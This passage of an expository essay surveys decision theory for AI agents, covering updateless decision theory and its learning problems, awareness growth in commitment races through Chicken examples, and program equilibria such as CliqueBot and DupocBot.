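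Several commenters were willing to keep paying. One compared the arrangement to a single mugging paid in installments. The comparison is fair, because repetition adds no new information and the odds are the same every week. Demski later conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition.

### Lizard World

Demski's second example does not depend on that intuition. In a normal thought experiment, the agent's prior matches the probabilities stated in the problem. A real agent has to learn what problem it is in, so it needs a broad prior that includes many strange possibilities. The agent in the example initially gives a 50 per cent probability to being in Lizard World, where lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake and generously reward any agent whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere, including on Earth.

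The agent then finds itself on Earth, where a predictor offers the ordinary counterfactual mugging with a $10,000 prize. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the agent is on Earth, but forfeits the lizards' reward if it is in Lizard World. If the reward is more than $4,950, UDT refuses to pay. Evidence that the agent is on Earth makes no difference, because UDT still judges policies by the original prior. Giving Lizard World a low prior probability helps only if the reward is limited. If that probability were one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $4.95 billion to make UDT refuse.

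Dai asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian agent might also refuse to eat apples all its life because its prior gives a high probability to a god who rewards this after death. He thought that a reasonable prior would make such possibilities unlikely, and that finding one was a philosophical problem. Demski replied that UDT has this problem as well as the lizard problem. No observation on Earth rules out the god, but an updateful agent can stop worrying about lizards once it sees that it is on Earth.

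Another commenter pointed out that a broad prior would also contain worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem, but did not expect the rewards and punishments to cancel out completely. He still thought an updateless agent with a broad prior would often be influenced more by imaginary alternatives than by what it knew about its own situation.

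The same problem can affect an AI that is meant to learn its values. In an example from the discussion, an AI is equally unsure whether to create rainbows or puppies. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The AI will find out which is right, so there are two possible worlds and four policies. The table gives the ex ante value of each policy, first when each hypothesis about value is applied only to the world where it is true, and then when it is applied equally to both worlds.

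| Policy | Counting one world | Counting both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, UDT learns what to value and acts on it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and under the rainbow hypothesis they have value in the puppy world too. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". He thinks they are hard to exclude from a broad prior, because facts about one world can include accurate simulations of another.

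### What it would mean for an updateless agent to learn

Demski proposes two definitions. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what the prior becomes as the agent updates on each new piece of information.

An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every *n*, there is a time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ. This requires that the same decisions eventually be optimal under the original prior and all the later ones. That never happens in the endless mugging, where paying is always optimal under P₀ and refusing is always optimal under a prior that includes the result of the toss. Learning-UDT is therefore possible only if the agent's prior leaves such cases out.

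An agent satisfies *Eventual Learning* if at each time *t* it follows UDT using the prior P_f(t), where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit. The agent judges its policies by old beliefs, but it gradually replaces those beliefs with more recent ones.

Suppose the agent receives one piece of information a week, beginning with the result of the toss, and *f*(*t*) is the number of complete 52-week periods that have passed. It pays in each of the first 51 weeks, $5,100 in total, then starts using P₁ and refuses. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $510,000. In week 520 it uses P₁₀, so if a predictor turns up with a newly tossed coin, it pays. Lizard World also stops determining what the agent does once the agent's working prior includes enough evidence that it is on Earth.

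A fully updateful agent also satisfies Eventual Learning, since *f*(*t*) can equal *t*. Demski has slower updating in mind, so that an agent facing a series of muggings with independent coins would learn to pay. He uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can fail to learn in ways that seem bad, even though applying UDT to a real problem assumes that the agent has already learned what the problem is. He does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

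Demski's essay includes an imaginary critic who argues that a UDT agent ignores what it has learned only when it has a good reason to, and that an agent that will eventually update has an incentive to modify itself so that it won't. Demski answers that a reason that looks good according to the prior may not be good, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense. An agent clever enough to see this might not want to remain updateless. We are also uncertain which prior we endorse, and would want an AI to correct a mistaken choice of prior rather than stick to it.

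One could instead keep UDT and restrict the prior to limit how much an agent's acts in one branch can matter in others. For example, the prior could cap the total influence of all the agent's later choices on any earlier event at 1, where a choice that changes the event's probability by five percentage points has an influence of 0.05. At most 20 choices could then have that much influence on the event, so no early event could dominate the agent's decisions forever. The limit is hard to justify. Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out endless muggings or Lizard Worlds, and compares the restriction to the common assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no fatal traps.

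Soto thought Demski was still hoping to avoid the trade-off. Another agent might punish any given update, so an agent that updates only in some cases gets the benefits of learning in those cases and the benefits of commitment in the rest, but never both in the same case. Demski accepted this and saw no conflict with his own view, because he only wanted agents to get some of each over a long series of decisions.

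### Hypotheses that bargain with each other

Demski also suggests treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a negotiation, instead of maximizing expected utility under fixed probabilities. In his example, an agent has $500 and will face five muggings that all depend on the same coin flip. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches. This is the Nash bargaining solution if each branch would get nothing without a deal.

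| Times it pays | Wealth if asked | Wealth in the other branch | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4.20 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6.10 million |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

UDT would pay all five times, because that gives the highest average. The bargaining agent pays twice and then stops. This fits the intuition that the first few payments are reasonable but that one branch should not give up everything for the other. The result depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If the branch asked for money could keep its $500 in that case, it would have no reason to agree to any payment.

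*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. The rule divides the prior into hypotheses, and the agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over the updateful policy, which is the fallback.

The rule's recommendation depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If every hypothesis treats the coin in Nesov's game as fair, a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under each, and the agent pays. If the game instead uses a digit of pi, and one hypothesis holds that the digit is even and another that it is odd, paying can only lose money under the first, so the agent refuses. The rule would also stop the agent from sacrificing everything on Earth to please lizards who rewarded pointless sacrifice, because under the Earth hypothesis that would be worse than the fallback. The rule seems to help less with Demski's original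 lizards. They reward updateful behavior, which is already the fallback, so on a simple reading their hypothesis would block any agreement to pay.

### Attempts to prove or build it

Researchers have begun to implement agents of roughly this kind. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Where the agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it chooses the policy with the best worst case across a set of possibilities.

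Its update rule keeps track of value in branches the agent has ruled out. Each hypothesis assigns a policy the value λE[*f*] + *b*, where E[*f*] is the expected return, λ is a weight and *b* is a constant. When an observation eliminates a branch, the rule adds that branch's expected return to *b*. In the version of counterfactual mugging with a $1,000 prize, an agent that saw heads would still count half of the $1,000 in favor of paying. Subtracting half of the $100 payment gives $450, the same value as before the toss.

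Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It correctly took only the opaque box when the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate, and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate than that. But they had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

In another experiment the agent did have to learn. It chose repeatedly between two options, one that gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and one that did so 30 per cent of the time. In risky worlds, the better option also carried a small chance of catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put that share at 1 per cent suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct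 prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse. Its median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

This kind of caution protects an agent from a bad prior, but it would make Alice lose her bargaining power in Chicken. If she can't put a probability on meeting the crazy driver, she would compare worst cases, which are −10 for always daring and −1 for swerving when the other driver dares. She would therefore swerve, and any predictor could take advantage of her.

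*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working paper, addresses whether an updateless agent that is still learning would want to modify itself. Demski and colleagues had shown that a UDT 1.0 agent would not, under assumptions that included the agent knowing the value of its best choice before knowing which choice that was. The working paper allows the agent to make errors and argues that if those errors shrink with experience, the average benefit the agent sees in modifying itself falls to zero. The proof needs further assumptions. One version requires the agent's likely behavior in one situation to be independent of what it does in another, and a different version requires the agent to explore.

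Neither condition fits a commitment race well. An average can fall to zero even if the agent occasionally makes a large mistake, but one mistaken commitment may be permanent. Exploring means trying options to see what happens, which is dangerous if an option is an irrevocable threat. Soto also mentions unpublished work suggesting that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. The work assumes that agents seldom encounter information that is harmful to learn, but whether this is true in a commitment race is disputed.

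Demski's essay leaves open whether a prior can be broad enough for an agent to learn about problems such as counterfactual mugging, yet free of the traps that stop UDT from learning. Constructing such a prior would show that a single agent can keep learning and keep the benefits of commitment across a wide range of environments. For bargaining, the proof would also have to cover opponents that learn and that choose their own commitments in response to how the agent will decide. Soto doesn't expect a solution that works for every prior, and would rather study which updates are safe in the environments that AIs will actually face. For Alice, this would mean finding out whether more or less than 18 per cent of drivers can pass as crazy.

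## Commitments made before all the possibilities have been thought of

The priors so far were sometimes wrong, but they covered everything that could happen. Alice gave a 2 per cent chance to crazy drivers, who dare whatever her policy is, but she could have failed to think of them at all.

An agent can plan for a possibility it is uncertain about by giving it some probability, but it gives no probability to a possibility it is unaware of, so that possibility plays no part in its plans. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering evidence or reflecting further. On this definition, a person can be unaware of something because she lacks the concepts for it, as early industrialists had no concept of a global greenhouse effect. She can also be unaware of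 something familiar, such as a career's effect on her health, because it doesn't occur to her when she is choosing.

One example is loosely based on Australian pest control in the 1920s. A conservationist can release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She is unsure whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it never occurs to her that the moth might become a pest itself. The real moth did wipe out the cactus, but some other species introduced to Australia to control pests did serious harm.

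Philosophers use the term awareness growth for coming to conceive of a new possibility. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, cannot handle it. An agent that follows this rule and is certain that either A or B is true will remain certain of this whatever it learns. If it then thinks of C, which is incompatible with both, the rule leaves C with a probability of zero.

Macé and colleagues point out that the pressure to commit early makes unawareness more likely, because an agent that commits earlier has less time to think of what matters. They worry, for example, that an early AI system might not conceive of the other side's idea of fairness. Suppose that in the earlier dispute over 100 units of computing power, Bob has never thought of any standard except an equal split. He might assume that only a bully would demand more than half, and commit to punishing anyone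 who does. If he then meets Alice, who sincerely thinks that 66.7 units is her fair share, he will have committed to a fight that he might have avoided by thinking for longer.

### Alice and the driver she hasn't thought of

If Alice knows from the start that her opponent may be a normal predictor or a crazy one, her best policy depends on *p*, her prior probability that the opponent is crazy. As before, her best policy changes at *p* = 1/10.

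| Probability of the crazy type | Always dare | Swerve if the other dares | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Always dare |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | Swerve if the other dares |

A "crazy" predictor need not be irrational, since Macé and colleagues also apply the word to an opponent that dares because it wrongly expected Alice to swerve or because it prefers to crash. They think unawareness is more likely to matter in richer bargaining problems, where the opponent may have committed because of a fairness principle Alice has never considered.

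Now suppose that Alice has thought only of the normal type. Always daring seems to guarantee her a payoff of 0, so she adopts that policy. Then the other car dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of the crazy type.

In an ordinary game, an agent's history consists of what it has observed and done. Here the history must also include what the agent is aware of, so Alice has three possible histories.

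| What the predictor does | Types Alice is aware of | Closed-minded Alice | Open-minded Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves | Normal only | Dares | Dares |
| Dares | Normal only | Dares | Dares |
| Dares | Normal and crazy | Dares | Swerves if her revised prior for the crazy type is above 10%, and otherwise dares |

The middle row describes a situation that Alice can plan for but will never be in, because seeing the predictor dare always makes her think of the crazy type.

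The closed-minded Alice acts as if she had never had this thought. She always follows her plan, but she will crash into any crazy driver she meets. Sometimes a closed-minded agent cannot follow its plan. If it discovers a rule that forbids its next move, for example, it has to find the closest permitted plan or reconsider.

The open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the start if she had thought of it, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. She therefore swerves only if she thinks she should have planned to, whereas an updateful Alice would update on the fact that the other driver has dared and swerve whatever her prior was.

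Suppose her revised prior for the crazy type is 20 per cent.

| | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded Alice | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded Alice | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If her revised prior is 5 per cent, the open-minded Alice keeps daring. The normal predictor foresees this and swerves, so her expected utility is −0.5, the same as the closed-minded Alice's. An updateful Alice gets −1 in either case. If the revised prior is accurate, the open-minded Alice always does as well as the better of the other two.

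### Daring in order to change her mind

The table also shows that open-mindedness can leave Alice worse off. Against a normal predictor, she gets −1 if she is open-minded and 0 if she is closed-minded. The predictor knows that seeing it dare will make the open-minded Alice think of the crazy type, and that she will then swerve. So it dares, although it would have swerved if she were certain to keep daring.

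Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent can profit in this way. More exactly, an agent is exploitable if, for some prior and some type of opponent, the opponent's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policy the agent then considers best does worse against that opponent than its original policy does. The comparison uses what the agent knows after its awareness has grown.

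They define two kinds of open-minded agent:

- An *ex ante optimal* open-minded agent revises its prior whenever its awareness grows. It then follows the best policy under the revised prior, choosing among policies that are consistent with what it has already done.
- An *unexploitable* open-minded agent does the same, unless changing its policy would make it exploitable. In that case it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

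No agent can always be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable. If Alice's revised prior for the crazy type is 20 per cent, the ex ante optimal policy is to swerve when the predictor dares. But a normal predictor can exploit that policy, and she can prevent this only by continuing to dare. She then gains 1 in the 80 per cent of cases where the predictor is normal but loses an extra 9 in the 20 per cent where it is crazy, for an average loss of 1.

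Macé and colleagues prefer ex ante optimality because they think the unexploitable version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice accepts her revised prior and wants the policy that is best under it, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her. An Alice who had known about both types from the start, with the same prior, would also have planned to swerve, and the normal predictor would have dared against her too. Open-mindedness therefore leaves Alice no worse off than if she had been fully aware all along.

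Kokotajlo doubts that this removes the original problem. If agents revise their priors whenever they encounter a strategy they hadn't thought of, each has a reason to commit to strategies that will surprise the others. An open-minded agent might give in to a threat because the threat made it aware that such threats were possible. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent's revised prior may be harder to influence than its beliefs after updating, since a threat it had already considered would leave its prior unchanged. But he wants to see how much of the problem this solves.

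The answer depends heavily on how Alice sets her revised prior. Suppose that 2 per cent of drivers are crazy. If she estimates this correctly, she keeps daring, and normal predictors have no reason to test her. If she instead follows the principle of indifference, she gives equal probability to every possibility she is aware of. She then gives the crazy type a probability of one half, swerves whenever the other driver dares, and always gets −1. If she had ignored the new possibility, she would have averaged −0.2. Macé and colleagues mention the principle of indifference only as an unrealistic illustration. They suggest that Alice might instead consider the evolutionary processes that could have shaped her opponents, and the strategies these would tend to produce.

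### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent that is open-minded today might still bind itself to its present policy. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do this only if at least one of three conditions held:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation than following a fixed policy.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
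- Others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, even when everything else is the same. For example, they may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

A commitment race could easily satisfy the last condition, because an agent in a race gains by being easy to predict. Unawareness also makes it harder for the agent to see what it would give up by closing its mind. Before Alice thinks of the crazy type, always daring seems certain to get her the best possible outcome. She sees no situation in which she would want to change this policy, so even a small gain in credibility would persuade her to make it permanent.

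She might hesitate if she knew that her first plans usually leave something out. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people can often predict that they will become aware of more possibilities, but not which ones. They argue that an agent can take this into account without departing far from standard decision theory. Macé and colleagues have not modeled such expectations, but note that a rigorous treatment of when to close one's mind would have to include them.

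### Keeping the old proportions

An open-minded agent needs a way to revise its prior. The best-known proposal is a rule that the economists Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains the rule with an example. Someone gives a probability of 0.4 to a cold, rainy day and 0.1 to a cold, snowy one. She then realizes that the day might be misty, which in this example excludes both rain and snow. Whatever probability she gives to mist, cold rain must remain four times as likely as cold snow. If she gives mist 0.2, every old probability shrinks by a fifth, so cold rain falls to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08.

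The rule does not determine how likely mist is, so it is of little use to Alice. She began with only one type of predictor in mind and has no proportions to preserve. She would satisfy the rule by giving the crazy type a probability of either 5 per cent or 20 per cent, although she should dare in one case and swerve in the other.

The rule also goes wrong in cases where there are proportions between old hypotheses to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a man whose partner has told him she will be working late. He sees her enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. An affair now seems less likely compared with an innocent friendship, and he is not being irrational in changing the proportions between these old hypotheses.

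In that example, the man thinks of a possibility outside those he had considered, which philosophers call expansion. Awareness can also grow by refinement, when someone divides an old possibility into more specific ones. Steele and Stefánsson think the rule fails here too. A woman is wondering whether the foreign-language film at her local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and then realizes that the language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and because she associates easy language with thrillers, she now finds a thriller more likely than before. Noticing another way films can differ has changed the relative probabilities of the old possibilities.

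A defender of the rule could say that the agent in these cases first keeps the old proportions and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the agent has received no further information that would explain the second step. They conclude that no general rule can separate the beliefs a new possibility affects from those it does not affect, since it may change how the agent understands all of them. They still think the old proportions should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

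Mahtani argues that even this more limited rule fails. She compares two cases with the same formal structure.

In one case, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. She hears someone singing in the shower and gives Bob and the landlord a probability of one half each. It then occurs to her that the flat may have another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that tails always shows a lion. He then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

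Suppose that each new possibility gets a probability of 0.2.

| Case | Before | Reasonable probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin toss | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the flat, the landlord and Bob should remain equally likely, but with the coin, heads and the lion should not. At first, the guest also thought that "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally likely. If she had to preserve every proportion, these two would stay equal and the other tenant would get zero probability. The limited rule avoids that problem in the flat, but applied to the coin it would make heads less likely than tails. Mahtani sees no way to decide from the form of the problem alone which proportions should stay fixed.

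Her explanation is that people often have attitudes toward possibilities that have not consciously occurred to them. A first-time guest at the flat might be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, while a close friend who has often stayed there would be astonished. Neither had thought of this possibility, but the difference in their surprise suggests they already had different attitudes toward it. Mahtani does not claim this is true of radically new concepts.

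Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from her cases. He divides awareness growth into two stages, in which the agent first revises the set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to cover them. He argues that rules such as reverse Bayesianism belong to the second stage, and that we can't state them properly without a theory of the first.

### How much does rationality require?

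Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, looks for a rule more systematically. He takes six existing arguments for conditionalization and tries to extend each from new evidence to new possibilities. Some are about avoiding bad bets and bad decisions, and others are about holding accurate beliefs. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they don't all support the same rule once they are extended to growing awareness.

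Two of the arguments place no limits on the agent's new beliefs. Two others require its current probabilities to be a weighted average of those it might hold after its awareness grows, which permits almost any change. Someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.5 could raise it to 0.9 after thinking of a new possibility, provided that some other discovery would have lowered it to 0.1. The last two require the agent to keep its old probabilities unchanged in cases of refinement, but place no limits on it in cases of expansion, such as Alice's discovery of the crazy type.

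Pettigrew thinks that requiring people to keep their old probabilities is too strict even for refinement. In his example, someone knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics and assigns a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. It would be reasonable for her to assign each of the four positions a probability of one quarter, because she would have done so if she had known about both kinds from the start. Jan would then be twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although the two were equally likely before.

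Keeping the old probabilities after an expansion would be a mistake. If each of the three positions has a probability of one third, a bet that pays £3 if a particular position is correct is worth £1. Someone who buys one such bet on each position for £1 breaks even if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If the buyer then realizes that Jan might be a leftist, she can see that she could lose all £3 and cannot profit.

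Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains how people respond to new possibilities much more loosely than how they respond to evidence. If the evidence permits several different priors, a person's own prior has authority for her only while she still sees the world through it. A new possibility can make her set that prior aside and choose again. This usually affects only a small part of what she believes, so the thought that Jan might be a leftist gives her no reason to doubt what she had for breakfast. But Pettigrew thinks no rule determines when a person should abandon her old beliefs.

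According to Pettigrew, people tend to abandon a belief when they realize that they would have started with different probabilities had they known about the new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities it would have started with, but on Pettigrew's account rationality often permits several answers. Jan's case shows how much can depend on how an agent divides up the possibilities. If Alice follows the principle of indifference and recognizes one normal type of predictor and one crazy type, she gives the crazy type a probability of 1 in 2 and swerves. If she distinguishes ten normal types and one crazy type, she gives the crazy type a probability of 1 in 11 and dares.

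Macé and colleagues leave this problem open. Their definition takes a method of setting priors as given, and they mention the principle of indifference and a preference for simple or natural hypotheses as starting points. They would also like agents to be able to revise their priors after discovering better principles for setting them, but are not sure that such principles exist. The problem is easier for philosophers who think that the evidence always determines a single correct set of probabilities, because the agent can adopt the correct set for its new situation. If Pettigrew is right, however, two open-minded AIs could think of the same possibility, revise their priors reasonably and still end up with incompatible policies.

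### Leaving room for "something else"

Alice might not need to revise her prior if she had allowed for surprises. She could give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something she hasn't thought of. Suppose she gives the catch-all 15 per cent and thinks that, if it is true, the other driver is 80 per cent likely to dare whatever she does. The chance of meeting such a driver is then 12 per cent, which is enough to make her plan to swerve. If she thought the driver was only 60 per cent likely to do so, the chance would be 9 per cent and she would plan to dare.

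A catch-all can therefore prevent some bad commitments, but Alice has to guess how drivers would behave under a hypothesis whose content she cannot describe. Defenders of open-mindedness add that a catch-all doesn't settle what she should do once she thinks of the crazy type specifically. She could keep relying on the guess she made when she knew less, or she could work out what her prior should have been. The two approaches may lead her to different policies, so she still has to choose between a closed and an open mind.

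Steele and Stefánsson raise the deeper objection that, to understand a catch-all such as "none of the above", an agent seems to need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which it lacks. They concede that this objection may go too far, because people have beliefs about many things that they can describe only vaguely. They conclude that an agent may use a catch-all but that rationality doesn't obviously require one.

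de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and rejects the argument that Bayesians must amend their theory to accommodate awareness growth. On her view, an agent whose awareness grows becomes able to tell apart possibilities that it previously lumped together. Alice's discovery of the crazy type would then be a refinement, because she would be picking out one part of "something else".

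If that is right, and if refinement leaves the total probability of the old hypothesis unchanged, a catch-all would also limit how much an opponent could influence Alice by surprising her. A new type picked out from a 15 per cent catch-all could get a probability of at most 15 per cent. If she had given the catch-all less than 10 per cent, no opponent could make her swerve by bringing a new type to mind. This would protect her from manipulation, but it would also leave her heading for a crash if she had made the catch-all too small. Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example and Pettigrew's example about Jan count against the assumption that refinement must leave the old hypothesis's total probability unchanged.

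### Can Alice know what she would have thought?

The open-minded Alice has to work out a prior she never had. Kokotajlo finds this suspicious, because it seems to require a clean separation between what she has learned from experience and what she could have worked out by thinking. She is supposed to ignore the fact that the other car has dared, but that fact made her think of the crazy type and may also affect how plausible that type now seems to her.

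Mahtani's account offers some help if Alice already had an attitude toward drivers who never back down, because her surprise on meeting one is then evidence of what her prior would have been. An AI might have a more direct method. If it had kept a copy of its earlier self, it could ask the copy how common such drivers were, without revealing what had happened. The question would make the copy aware that such drivers might exist but give it no evidence that the other car had dared. The copy's answer would still depend on how it sets priors, and that method might be the source of the error.

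The difficulty is greater when an agent becomes aware of a mathematical claim at the same moment that it learns the claim is true. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi, for example, the agent would have to decide what probability it should have given to a claim that it now knows how to prove. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of such priors. Defenders of open-mindedness reply that every theory that relies on priors over mathematics has this problem, whether or not awareness can grow. The reply is fair, but it does not resolve Kokotajlo's worry about races. Agents learn about each other partly by reasoning, and one that thinks for longer may both conceive of new strategies and work out that its opponent will use them. Macé and colleagues explicitly leave logical uncertainty out of their framework.

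### Can unknown possibilities be weighed at all?

DiGiovanni argues that when people judge which of two strategies would be better for the world as a whole, the possibilities they have missed often leave them with no good reason to prefer either. He gives each strategy a set of expected values, one for every reasonable way of assigning probabilities. One strategy is better than another only if it does better under all of those assignments. Otherwise the two are incomparable, and he thinks averaging the values would only hide how little is known.

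In Chicken, suppose Alice considers every value of *p* from 2 to 30 per cent reasonable. Always daring is then worth from −0.2 to −3, depending on *p*, and swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1. Neither policy is better across the whole range, so by DiGiovanni's standard she cannot say which is better ex ante. An open-minded agent in this position could not identify the policy it should have chosen, and would have to decide in some other way.

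His argument is about attempts to improve the whole future, and he accepts that people can usually estimate well enough when pursuing more local goals. Alice's problem is much narrower, because she knows the payoffs and only needs to judge whether *p* is above one in ten. A driver with long experience of the road might be able to tell. An early AI system making its first serious commitment to another powerful AI would have no such experience, and might also be unsure of the payoffs.

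One reply is that failing to find a possibility after a thorough search is some evidence that it is unlikely or unimportant. If Alice spent a year looking for types of driver that would make daring a mistake and found none, she could be more confident in daring than if she had spent a minute. But an agent that commits in a hurry has not made such a search.

DiGiovanni also points out that people think of a biased sample of the possibilities. Interests, habits and chance encounters influence which ones occur to them, and a bias is hard to correct when its direction is unknown. In bargaining, the direction is sometimes easier to guess, because an opponent may choose which possibilities to bring up. A normal predictor has reason to make Alice think of drivers who never swerve, but no reason to remind her that most drivers who seem crazy are bluffing. She should therefore give less weight to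 a possibility when whoever raised it benefits from her taking it seriously. However, a truly crazy driver would bring the same possibility to her mind by daring her, so she still needs to estimate how common such drivers are.

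## Commitments designed to prevent conflict

The races described so far end badly because each agent commits to a demand without planning for the case where the other side has done the same. Agents could instead write commitments that make their behavior depend on what the other has committed to, limit the damage when demands clash, or give them time to withdraw. A simple escape clause is not enough, because the other side can exploit it, as in the earlier example of two AIs that each demand 60 per cent.

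### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses the player's act. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates his approach with this Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
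|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the ordinary game, both players defect and get 0. Suppose instead that both submit Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

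CliqueBot is brittle, because two versions of it will defect against each other if their code differs by a single character, even if they behave the same way. In 2022, Critch and colleagues described a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

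When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that both copies cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed that the copies do find the proof if the length limit is high enough.

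Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2010, the commitment folk theorem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarize what such theorems have in common. With the right kind of conditional commitments, players can reach any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, provided each gets at least what it could guarantee itself by acting alone.

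This leaves many equilibria. In the Chicken table used earlier, a driver can guarantee −1 by swerving. Conditional commitments can therefore support an equilibrium in which Row always dares, one in which Column always dares, and one in which they toss a coin to decide who dares. They can even support one in which a shared random signal makes both drivers crash one time in 20 and swerve otherwise. Each driver then expects −0.975 and will not deviate if the other's program responds to any deviation by daring.

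The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but bargainers disagree about which to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how programs that can read each other may still fail to agree. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first assistant's employer gets 3 from meeting in slot 1, and the second's gets 3 from slot 2. Each employer gets 1 from any other slot, and both get 0 if they don't meet. If each assistant expects the other's program to insist on its own favorite slot but give way to a program that never gives way, its best response is to submit a program that never gives way. Both assistants do this, so their employers don't meet.

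### What computer-checked proofs have established

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues wrote out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Lean's checking means readers don't have to trust the agents' reasoning, but they still have to trust that the definitions describe the intended game.

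One of the theorems determines what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Making the same swap throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so when the two programs meet, their proof searches succeed or fail together and they act in opposite ways. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

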